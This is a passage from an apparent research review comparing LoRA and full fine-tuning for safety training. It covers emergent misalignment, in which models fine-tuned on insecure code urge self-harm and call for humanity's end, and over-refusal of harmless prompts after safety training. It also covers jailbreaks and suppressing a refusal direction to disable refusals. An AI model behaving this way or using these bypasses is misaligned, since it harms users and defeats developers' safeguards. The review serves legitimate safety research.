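Xue and Mirzasoleiman also varied the rank in the 14-billion-parameter model. For each rank, they took the checkpoints from the ten passes and kept those that no other checkpoint beat on both safety and reasoning. Rank 1 gave the best combinations on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. The comparison was fair to the higher ranks, because they held α and the learning rate fixed, which gives every rank a similar start under the standard α/r scaling. However, AIME has only 30 problems, and picking checkpoints by their test scores favors those that scored well by chance. The results are good evidence that rank 1 is not much worse than higher ranks, but weaker evidence that it is better.

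Adding adapters to the attention matrices made little difference. The feed-forward block in these models has three matrices. The gate and up-projection matrices each turn the internal state into a longer list of numbers. The block processes the gate's list further, multiplies the two lists together, and uses the down-projection matrix to return the result to the original width. Adapters on the up-projection matrices alone did about as well as adapters on all three, and better on the programming tests, while adapters on the gate or down-projection matrices alone did worse.

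The results also depended on which layers were adapted. The model has 48 layers, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried rank-1 up-projection adapters on 16 layers at a time. Adapting layers 17 to 32 worked as well as adapting all 48 on AIME and GPQA and slightly worse on programming. Adapting layers 5 to 20 or layers 25 to 40 gave noticeably worse combinations of safety and reasoning. Each up-projection in this model has 5,120 inputs and 13,824 outputs, so the 16 adapters together have about 300,000 parameters, or 0.002% of the model.

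Full fine-tuning on the same refusals changed the weights in many more directions. In most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. The best rank-1 approximation of such an update keeps only 1% to 2.5% of its squared size (1 divided by the stable rank). Yet rank-1 training made the model about as safe as full fine-tuning did. It can't have done this by approximating the full update, so it must have made a different change to the weights that also produces refusals. A high stable rank in the full update therefore doesn't mean that a rank-1 adapter will fail at the same task.

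Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that most of the full update is unnecessary for safety and interferes with reasoning. The missing 97.5% to 99% could also include changes that matter for harmful requests unlike the ones they tested. An experiment could test this by cutting each full update down to its strongest piece and checking which harmful requests the model still refuses.

Rank 1 also allows more change than the name suggests, because the ranks of adapters on different layers can add up. Adapters on three matrices in each of 48 layers make 144 separate rank-1 updates. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) restricts the adapters differently, by making every layer share the same ones. A separate network generates these shared adapters from descriptions of the safety policies a user wants. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adapters raised the share of safe responses from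 80.0% to 97.6%, compared with 97.0% for ordinary training on reasoning about the policies. The experiments did not compare ranks, but the result suggests that different layers don't need different updates for the model to refuse.

Refusal may need so little because it depends on a few tokens early in the response. Fu and colleagues compared a small model's predictions with and without a safety instruction on 500 harmful requests. The predictions differed most in the first ten tokens of the response, and the difference faded after about 30. Words that begin an answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", accounted for much of the difference. An adapter that changes how a response begins can therefore turn an answer into a refusal without changing much else.

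### Excess rank and forgetting

To explain when a low rank protects existing abilities, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a regression model that consists of a single matrix W. It begins as Θ_base, which solves an old task perfectly, and then learns a new task with the solution Θ_ft. The old task stands for reasoning and the new one for safety. Each task's inputs carry information in certain directions, and the directions for the two tasks are perpendicular. The inputs also contain noise in all other directions. The loss on the new task is

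s²‖PW − Θ_ft‖² + σ²‖(I − P)W‖²

Here P keeps only the new task's directions, s is the strength of the signal, σ is the strength of the noise, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term measures how badly W does the new task. The second penalizes anything W does in the other directions, including the old ability, because it turns noise into errors. Full fine-tuning eventually reduces both to zero, so it erases the old ability completely.

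LoRA can add only r pieces to W. Suppose the new task needs r_ft of them. Under the paper's assumptions, the best rank-r update uses r_ft pieces to learn the new task and the rest to cancel the strongest pieces of Θ_base, which reduces the second term. If C is the loss on the old task when W has lost the ability entirely, the damage is at most about

C × (r − r_ft) / (stable rank of Θ_base)

Excess rank therefore does less harm when the old ability is spread over many directions. With three pieces too many, the limit is 2.5% of C for a stable rank of 118.5 and 19% for a stable rank of 15.5. In simulations by Xue and Mirzasoleiman, a wide range of ranks did well on both tasks when the stable rank was 118.5, a narrow range did when it was 15.5, and none did when it was 1.2.

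The adapter also fails if its rank r is too low, because it can't learn a new task whose solution has a stable rank far above r. In the regression model, LoRA therefore has the advantage when the new task is simple and the old ability is complex.

But its conclusion about full fine-tuning depends on training to convergence. Under gradient descent, W learns the new task at a speed proportional to s² and loses the old ability at a speed proportional to σ². If the noise is a tenth as strong as the signal, forgetting is 100 times slower than learning. By the time the error in the new task's weights has shrunk by a factor of 22,000, the old weights have shrunk by only about 10%, which loses less than 1% of C. Full fine-tuning that stopped at this point would do well on both tasks. Safety training usually makes only a few passes through the data, so the theorem doesn't establish that full fine-tuning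 must cause forgetting in practice.

### Instruction-tuned models

The regression model predicts that LoRA will protect the ability to follow ordinary instructions less well than reasoning, if following instructions is the simpler ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to refuse harmful requests and then measuring its remaining ability on three language-understanding tasks. LoRA no longer gave a good combination of safety and ability.

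This result comes from one small model, with less than a quarter of the parameters of any of the reasoning models. The researchers also did not measure the dimension of either ability, so the failure could have to do with the model's size or the choice of tests.

LoRA did much better on larger instruction-tuned models. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained four of them on about 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) paired with safe responses. They used full fine-tuning on these examples alone, full fine-tuning with 12,000 general instructions mixed in, and LoRA on the safety examples alone. The table gives the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded and the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MATH-500, a set of maths problems:

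| Model | Training | Attacks that succeeded | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full, mixed data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full, mixed data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
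| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Full | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Full, mixed data | 29.4 | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 29.6 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Full | 0.1 | 45.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Full, mixed data | 14.5 | 74.7 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LoRA | 6.1 | 73.3 | 71.0 |

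The fully fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models scored under 10% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Forgetting facts alone would not lower scores below chance, so these models must often have failed to give an answer in the required form. Mou and colleagues looked at the responses and found that the models often refused harmless requests. As with the reasoning models, part of the measured loss of ability comes from over-refusal.

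These runs used a learning rate of 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA, because Mou and colleagues had seen full fine-tuning cause severe forgetting at high rates. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a rate 50 times higher for full fine-tuning. Since full fine-tuning on safety data alone still did serious damage at the lower rate, a poor learning rate is unlikely to explain all of LoRA's advantage.

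The two methods did not produce equally safe models, though. Full fine-tuning on safety data blocked nearly every attack, while LoRA let through 6% to 8% of attacks on three of the models. Fewer training passes or an even lower learning rate might have given full fine-tuning a similar balance. Mixing in general data was one attempt to do this, but on both Qwen models it did worse than LoRA on all three measures, except MMLU on the larger model.

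When the researchers trained on the same safety data with Direct Preference Optimization instead, the LoRA models were safer than the original models but less safe than the fully fine-tuned ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, 29.4% of attacks succeeded after LoRA training and 16.0% after full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned model kept its MMLU score but lost 4.8 points on MATH-500, while the LoRA model lost nothing on either test. The adapters may simply have changed the model too little to make it as safe as full fine-tuning did.

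Rank had only a slight effect in supervised training. Setting it too high reduced the safety gain, and setting it too low did more damage to general ability. The regression model, however, predicts more damage to general ability at higher ranks. The 14-billion-parameter model did best at rank 16.

Mou and colleagues believe LoRA preserves abilities because its updates act on input directions that the original matrices hardly use. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original matrix. The highest cosine similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But an adapter's similarity is low even before training, because its input directions come from the rows of A, which start at random, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016. Perpendicular updates can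 also be harmful. Shuttleworth and colleagues traced part of LoRA's forgetting to strong new directions that were nearly perpendicular to all the original ones.

Training a series of new safety adapters caused little forgetting in a short test. Mou and colleagues divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while the MMLU score fell only from 54.5% to 53.7%. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw rapid forgetting when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row. Mou and colleagues may have seen less because all three rounds taught nearly the same behaviour.

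### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar requests

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested only direct harmful requests. They left out jailbreaks, arguing that stopping them usually takes further defences, such as input filters. Their finding that rank 1 is enough therefore applies only to the easiest kind of refusal. An adapter that mostly changes how a response begins might be easy to get around.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning under attack. Their method builds on evidence that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its internal states, so an attack can disable them by suppressing that direction. The method finds such a direction, removes it and trains the model to refuse without it. It does this ten times, each time also removing all the directions found before. This should give the model several independent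 ways to refuse. Another part of the loss keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

Six kinds of attack succeeded 1.6% of the time on average against five fine-tuned models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the models were fully fine-tuned. The fifth, Qwen2.5-14B, was trained with LoRA, which reduced its average attack success rate from 28.5% to 1.1%.

Coalson and Hong trained Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B with full fine-tuning and with rank-128 adapters on all linear layers. With adapters, the attack success rate and the average score on six general tests stayed within about 0.6 points of full fine-tuning. Learning several independent ways to refuse seems likely to require more rank than learning one, but the comparison covers only rank 128, so it can't show how much is needed.

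The LoRA models also refused fewer harmless prompts. Llama3-8B answered 97.2% of them with LoRA and 95.2% with full fine-tuning, and Gemma2-9B answered 94.4% with LoRA and 86.1% with full fine-tuning. Each figure averages the rates on two sets of prompts, 1,000 ordinary instructions and 50 harmless requests that look harmful. Coalson and Hong suggest that training fewer parameters may limit side effects. The fully fine-tuned Gemma model answered 96.2% of the ordinary instructions, so most of LoRA's advantage on Gemma must come from the harmful-looking requests, of which the LoRA model answered at least seven more. Fifty requests is a small sample for a general conclusion, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports the opposite result for classifiers trained on labels alone, which flagged more harmless prompts with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

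No published study of harmful requests appears to have varied the adapter's rank and measured refusals of harmless requests at each rank. The closest is *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), which is about irrelevant requests instead of harmful ones. The researchers trained models to do certain tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and to refuse everything else. They then tested whether the models still did the permitted tasks and refused types of request not seen in training.

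The effect of rank on Mistral 7B depended on the training method:

- With Direct Preference Optimization, results improved steadily as the rank rose, though only slightly when the permitted task was summarising.
- With Circuit Breakers, results were best at a middling or fairly high rank and then got worse. This method makes the internal states for unwanted requests perpendicular to what they were, which disrupts the model's output.
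- With supervised training, there was no clear trend.

Yunis and colleagues suspect that Circuit Breakers becomes hard to optimise at high ranks. The improvement with Direct Preference Optimization is unlikely to come from extra storage capacity, because the preference labels contained very little information. The preferred response to every unwanted request was the same refusal.

The training method also made a large difference when the rank stayed at 16. In one experiment, the permitted tasks involved classifying and generating text, and the models learned to refuse maths problems and program execution. They refused unfamiliar types of request, such as general questions, 28% of the time after supervised training, 54% after Direct Preference Optimization and 79% after Circuit Breakers. A frozen-backbone classifier rejected 91% of these requests, but also 19% of the permitted ones.

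## How far narrow training spreads under LoRA and full fine-tuning

Two models can fit the same training examples equally well but learn different things from them. For example, one might learn to prefer quality while the other learns to prefer length. An adapter's limited capacity might affect what a model learns, as well as how well it learns it. Researchers have studied this mainly through emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data begins to misbehave much more widely.

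### Emergent misalignment

In work first reported in 2025 and later published as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for the end of humanity.

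Most later studies use the same eight open-ended questions. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not cause this misalignment.

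Very small adapters can also produce broad misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on openly harmful text, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and found this with a single rank-1 adapter. They also found it with full fine-tuning, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the result in Qwen2.5-14B with both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters.

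The misbehaviour seems to depend on something the model had already learned. Soligo and colleagues (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) extracted a single direction from the internal states of a model with a rank-1 adapter. They could steer the original model with this direction, and removing it from three fine-tuned models reduced the misbehaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) found a similar feature in GPT-4o, which they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, where rewards carry so little information that training must mostly have selected a persona the model could already produce.

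### The same data under both methods

These results show that rank 1 is enough for narrow training to spread. To test whether low rank makes spreading more likely, Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, both with rank-32 adapters on all linear layers and with full fine-tuning. They kept the starting weights, prompt format, batch size and number of steps (750, one pass through the data) the same. For each run, they trained a matched control on secure answers to coding requests, and they sampled 100 answers to each of the eight questions.

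Over four random seeds, 3.4% of the LoRA models' answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of the fully fine-tuned models' answers. The rates for the secure-code controls were 0.1% with LoRA and 0.2% with full fine-tuning. The result was similar when training started from the version of Qwen that had not yet been trained as an assistant (1.8% against 0.1%). The LoRA rate varied a lot between seeds. It was 4.8% in a fifth seed, but only 0.1% in one of the original four, the same as the control.

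The two methods used different hardware, training code and learning rates (0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning). LoRA usually needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, but Drake and Eberstadt divided α by √r instead of r. This made LoRA's early updates almost six times as large as under the standard formula, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. The code and hardware don't explain the gap, because 3.5% of LoRA's answers were misaligned in a one-seed control that used the same code, learning rate and type of GPU as full fine-tuning.

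However, the learning rate for full fine-tuning was probably too high. Drake and Eberstadt tried five settings, with one run each:

| Learning rate | Passes | Misaligned answers out of 800 | Same, secure-code control | Coherent prose answers | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 196 | 0.159 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 429 | 0.178 |
| 0.00002 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 87 | 0.202 |
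| 0.00005 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.277 |
| 0.00002 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 81 | 0.088 |

In the one-pass runs, the loss fell with every reduction in the learning rate, so the best rate was the lowest one tested.

The fine-tuned models often answered the eight questions with code, which this scoring does not count as misaligned, so the number of prose answers matters. At the main learning rate, 702 of the fully fine-tuned model's 800 answers were code. Of its coherent prose answers, 1.1% were misaligned at the main rate and 3.1% at the lowest rate, compared with 6.1% for LoRA in the same seed. The tenfold gap in the headline figures shrinks to about twofold at the lowest rate, which suited full fine-tuning best, although six misaligned answers are too few for a precise estimate.

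A test on a related model suggests some gap remains. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and asked it to reason step by step, which raised the share of prose answers to about 90%. At most 1.8% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned. With LoRA and without that prompt, 4.0% of all the Coder model's answers were misaligned.

### Rank and learning rate

The spread also depended on the adapter's rank. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The higher-rank models answered in code more often, but the misaligned share also fell among coherent prose answers, from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. If a larger adapter simply had more room for bad behaviour, one would expect the share to rise with rank.

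Rank also affects how far training gets in a given number of steps, so Drake and Eberstadt repeated the lowest and highest ranks at two other learning rates:

| Rank | Learning rate | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, coherent prose (%) | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 3.8 | 19.6 | 0.179 |
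| 64 | 0.000003 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 0.155 |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.145 |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.142 |

The researchers had predicted that narrow training would spread more with a rank-1 adapter than with a rank-64 adapter at every learning rate. The prediction was wrong at the lowest learning rate, where the rank-1 adapter learned almost nothing. They now attribute the pattern to rank and learning rate together.

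These six runs fit a single curve, with the share of misaligned prose answers rising from 0% to 19.6% and then dropping to 1.7% as the loss falls. A rank-1 adapter might therefore behave like a rank-64 adapter if it reached the same loss, but no rank-1 adapter did, so this comparison can't separate the effect of rank from that of progress in training. The rank-32 adapter doesn't quite fit the curve, since its loss was no higher than 0.144 and 6.6% of its prose answers were misaligned.

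In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training on insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers at any rank, so low rank was also not enough to cause the spread in these smaller models.

### Movement inside the model

So few answers to the eight questions were misaligned that they are a noisy measure, so Drake and Eberstadt also looked at the model's internal states. To find a direction for the misaligned persona, they averaged late-layer states over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. They then measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's average state on a fixed set of texts. The cosine similarity between this shift and the persona direction was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. For a random direction it was about zero.

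LoRA thus seems to have moved the model towards the persona and full fine-tuning away from it, but only when tested on the same answers that defined the direction. On 200 unrelated answers, every adapter also moved the assistant model slightly away from the persona, with similarities of −0.03 to −0.08. Full fine-tuning moved it further away, with a similarity of −0.21.

Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away from the persona by almost the same amount as full fine-tuning on insecure code (both averaged −0.07), so the movement doesn't show that full fine-tuning counteracts harmful training data. With LoRA, training on secure code produced almost no movement along the persona direction in the original test.

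The direction does affect behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt added it to the states of models not trained on insecure code, 2.8% of answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same size.

### A cheap way to lower the loss

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to how much capacity each solution needs. The model already contains a malicious persona, and a malicious character is more likely to write insecure code. A small adapter can therefore lower the training loss by strengthening that persona, which affects answers on every subject. With more capacity, training can build a separate mechanism for insecure code, which makes the persona unnecessary.

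A low-rank adapter can learn a narrow solution instead of the broad one. A rank-1 update responds to a single input direction, and if only coding requests had a component in that direction, the update would leave every other answer unchanged. The explanation for the broad solution therefore has to be about which solution training finds most easily. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that the broad solution has a lower loss and is more stable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules to find a narrower solution, but found no strong example with a similar or lower training loss.

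Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the persona lowers the loss by moving the original model's internal states slightly towards it. The loss on insecure code fell with a slope of 0.52, while moving the states in a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only 0.004, as expected if the model no longer needed the persona. But the original model's loss on secure code also fell, with a slope of 0.37, even though training on secure code doesn't cause misbehaviour. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something other than malice, perhaps from parts of the direction that help with code in general.

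Blocking the persona during training gives better evidence that a rank-32 adapter can represent a fairly narrow lesson, although ordinary training did not produce one. Drake and Eberstadt trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code while removing the persona direction from the internal states at every step, then tested the models without removing it. Over three seeds, 0.8% to 1.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% when they removed a random direction during training instead. In the one seed where they report both figures, the model trained without the persona direction still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random direction.

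Misalignment also fell when a note in the training prompts presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. None of the 800 answers in any of three seeds was misaligned. However, only about 10% of these models' coherent code was insecure, instead of 27%, so misalignment may have fallen partly because they learned less of the original task.

### Openly harmful advice

With openly harmful data, full fine-tuning spread misalignment almost as widely as LoRA did, so a developer would gain little by choosing it to limit that spread. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same 32-billion-parameter assistant on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, and 22.1% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned after full fine-tuning and 25.1% after LoRA. After training on good medical advice, the rates were 1.0% with full fine-tuning and 0.3% with LoRA.

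To explain both results, Drake and Eberstadt propose that breadth depends on the training method's capacity and on how far the natural solution to the training task lies from the region of broad misalignment. In their account, insecure code is far from that region, so the model adopts the persona only when the method has limited capacity. Bad medical advice is close enough that learning it leads to broad misalignment under both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

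Distance is the weak part of this account because nobody has a good measure of it. Ratings of explicit harm in the training text rose from insecure code to medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, but the rates of misaligned answers after full fine-tuning did not follow that order (0.1%, 21.7%, 13.9% and 6.4%, respectively). A direct measurement of distance barely separated the medical advice from the code, although their rates were the furthest apart. The slope of the loss along the persona direction does put the four datasets in the right order, but chance alone would do that one time in 24. Drake and Eberstadt also measured these slopes after fine-tuning, so the result was not a prediction.

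Steering a model away from the persona during training can make it more misaligned afterwards. During full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction from the model's internal states, then stopped before the test. Averaged over three seeds, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Subtracting a random direction did not raise the rate in either model. Training probably pushed the model further towards the persona to make up for the subtraction, and the extra push remained when the subtraction stopped.

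Drake and Eberstadt conclude that blocking the persona helps with covert data, such as insecure code, and can backfire with openly harmful data. But the two experiments differed in more than their data. The successful one removed the whole component along the persona direction while training an adapter. The unsuccessful one subtracted a fixed amount during full fine-tuning, and the model could learn to offset that amount. The difference between the interventions alone could explain the opposite results.

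### Evidence from other models

The main comparison covers one model family, and results from other models don't fit a simple rule that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's service, which they describe as full-weight fine-tuning. Average alignment scores on the eight questions fell from 93.3 to 41.9 for GPT-4.1 and from 93.2 to 67.7 for GPT-4o, while the secure-code controls did not get worse. Drake and Eberstadt say that Wang and colleagues' report on GPT-4o doesn't specify whether training changed every weight. If it did, they suggest, insecure code may lie closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o. They can't measure that distance, and their explanation is hard to refute because it can assume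 whatever distance fits each model's results.

LoRA also often fails to produce the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with rank-32 adapters, and only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Domingues and colleagues used the same rank to train eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on insecure code, and the average rate on the eight questions was 0.00. They did find an increase in discriminatory answers on a wider set of tests, so the eight questions can miss some of the spread.

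Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late in the models that developed it, after they had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code skill. This timing also fits poorly with the idea of an easy shortcut, which one would expect a model to take early. Drake and Eberstadt's rank-64 adapters showed the opposite relationship between learning and misalignment, with less misalignment at the learning rates that reduced the loss further.

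In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), trained behaviours spread beyond the training data with rank-64 adapters but not with rank-16 ones. The rank-64 recipe also used an α of 256 instead of 32 and left out the last layers, so the higher rank may not be the cause.

### Good lessons as well as bad

If low capacity favours broad solutions that a model already has, it should do so in safety training too. A small adapter trained to refuse a few kinds of harmful request might strengthen a general tendency to refuse, while full fine-tuning might learn to recognise only those kinds. Low rank would then help a model refuse unfamiliar harmful requests, but could also make it refuse more harmless ones. This would fit the success of rank-1 safety training on reasoning models, but it is an untested inference from experiments on harmful data.

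Good behaviour can spread from narrow data. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. But fast recoveries can be misleading. Rao and colleagues at first found that models recovered after about 40 examples of safe financial advice and then resisted further harmful training, with both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. The safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the team made the lengths similar, harmful training could misalign the models again.

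The closest evidence on refusals and rank points the other way. Yunis and colleagues got better results from higher ranks with Direct Preference Optimization. But their models learned to refuse irrelevant requests, not harmful ones, so a general tendency to refuse harm may not have helped much. A direct test would be to train adapters of several ranks to refuse one category of harmful request, stop each at the same loss, and compare how often they refuse other harmful requests and similar but harmless ones.

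## Tests of how durable safety training is

Fine-tuning a chat model after its release can weaken its refusals, even if the new data are harmless. The leading explanations for this concern what safety training teaches, and they apply to full fine-tuning as much as to LoRA. If low rank were also a cause, safety training done with an adapter would be a poor guide to how long a developer's own safety training lasts.

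### The first few tokens of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which have had no chat or safety training. On 330 harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 68.6% and 85.4% of the time, respectively. When the researchers made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

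The chat models seem to have learned mostly to open with a refusal. On harmful requests, Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token of a set of harmful answers, and found that it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

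The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability of its first token. This doesn't stop the model from continuing a harmful answer that has already begun. Qi and colleagues think ordinary safety training encourages this shortcut, for two reasons that don't involve rank. First, people who write example refusals don't write ones that break off a half-finished harmful answer. Second, in reinforcement learning, a policy that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for how it would continue one.

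Qi and colleagues made the Llama chat model's safety training deeper by fine-tuning it on 256 more harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in harmless instructions to protect the model's other abilities. Before this training, the model continued a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given its first five tokens, and 57.0% of the time when given 40. Afterwards, the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

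The retrained model, with its deeper refusals, also lost less of its safety than the original when the researchers fine-tuned both on harmless tasks. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its refusals, though in several cases less thoroughly than it broke the original's.

Protecting the first tokens during later fine-tuning helped as well. Qi and colleagues multiplied the usual gradient at each token by

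w = 2 / (1 + (p/q)^β)

where p is the probability that the model being fine-tuned gives to the token, and q is the probability that the original chat model gave it. Training starts with p = q and w = 1. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, w is 0.02 for β = 2 and 0.89 for β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the start of the answer could change much less than the remainder.

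Ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised Llama's harmful compliance from 1.5% to 23.4%. Fine-tuning with a constraint on the model's outputs raised it only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1 against 51.7). On maths problems, the constraint reduced performance more, lowering accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, and there was less harm to prevent because ordinary fine-tuning raised harmful compliance only to 3.3%. The constraint doesn't restrict the rank of the weight update, so a low-rank update isn't necessary for preserving refusals.

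Later work supports the emphasis on a small part of the output. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identified 50 tokens, including "cannot" and "but", whose probabilities were much higher in a safety-trained Qwen2.5 model than in its base model. Making these tokens more likely reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens had no such effect. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, which suggests that the model can refuse in other words. However, the paper uses the name Qwen2.5-7B for the base model, so this test may be weak evidence of how much the safety-trained model depends on those tokens.

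Changing the training method can also strengthen the effect of safety training later in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of Direct Preference Optimization suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version, averaged over three models.

### Refusal directions and safety subspaces

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues identified one direction in the internal states of each chat model they studied that controls refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer when they suppressed this direction. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests.

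A rank-1 update can strengthen a single direction whenever the input is a harmful request, which fits the finding that rank-1 adapters are enough to teach reasoning models to refuse.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, though those for safety were closer to one another than to the rest. Steering a model along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of refusal features that all the categories share, plus others specific to each.

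In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 finding by Wei and colleagues that the weights important for safety are sparse, low-rank and separate from those important for general ability. They use this to restore refusals in fine-tuned models. They estimate a safety update, keep only the part that lies in a low-rank subspace, and add it to the fine-tuned model. For a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned to classify news, this raised refusals on one test from 4% to 100% and lowered classification accuracy only from 86% to 85%. An earlier method that adds the whole safety update gave 51% refusals and 69% accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods did about equally well on this test.

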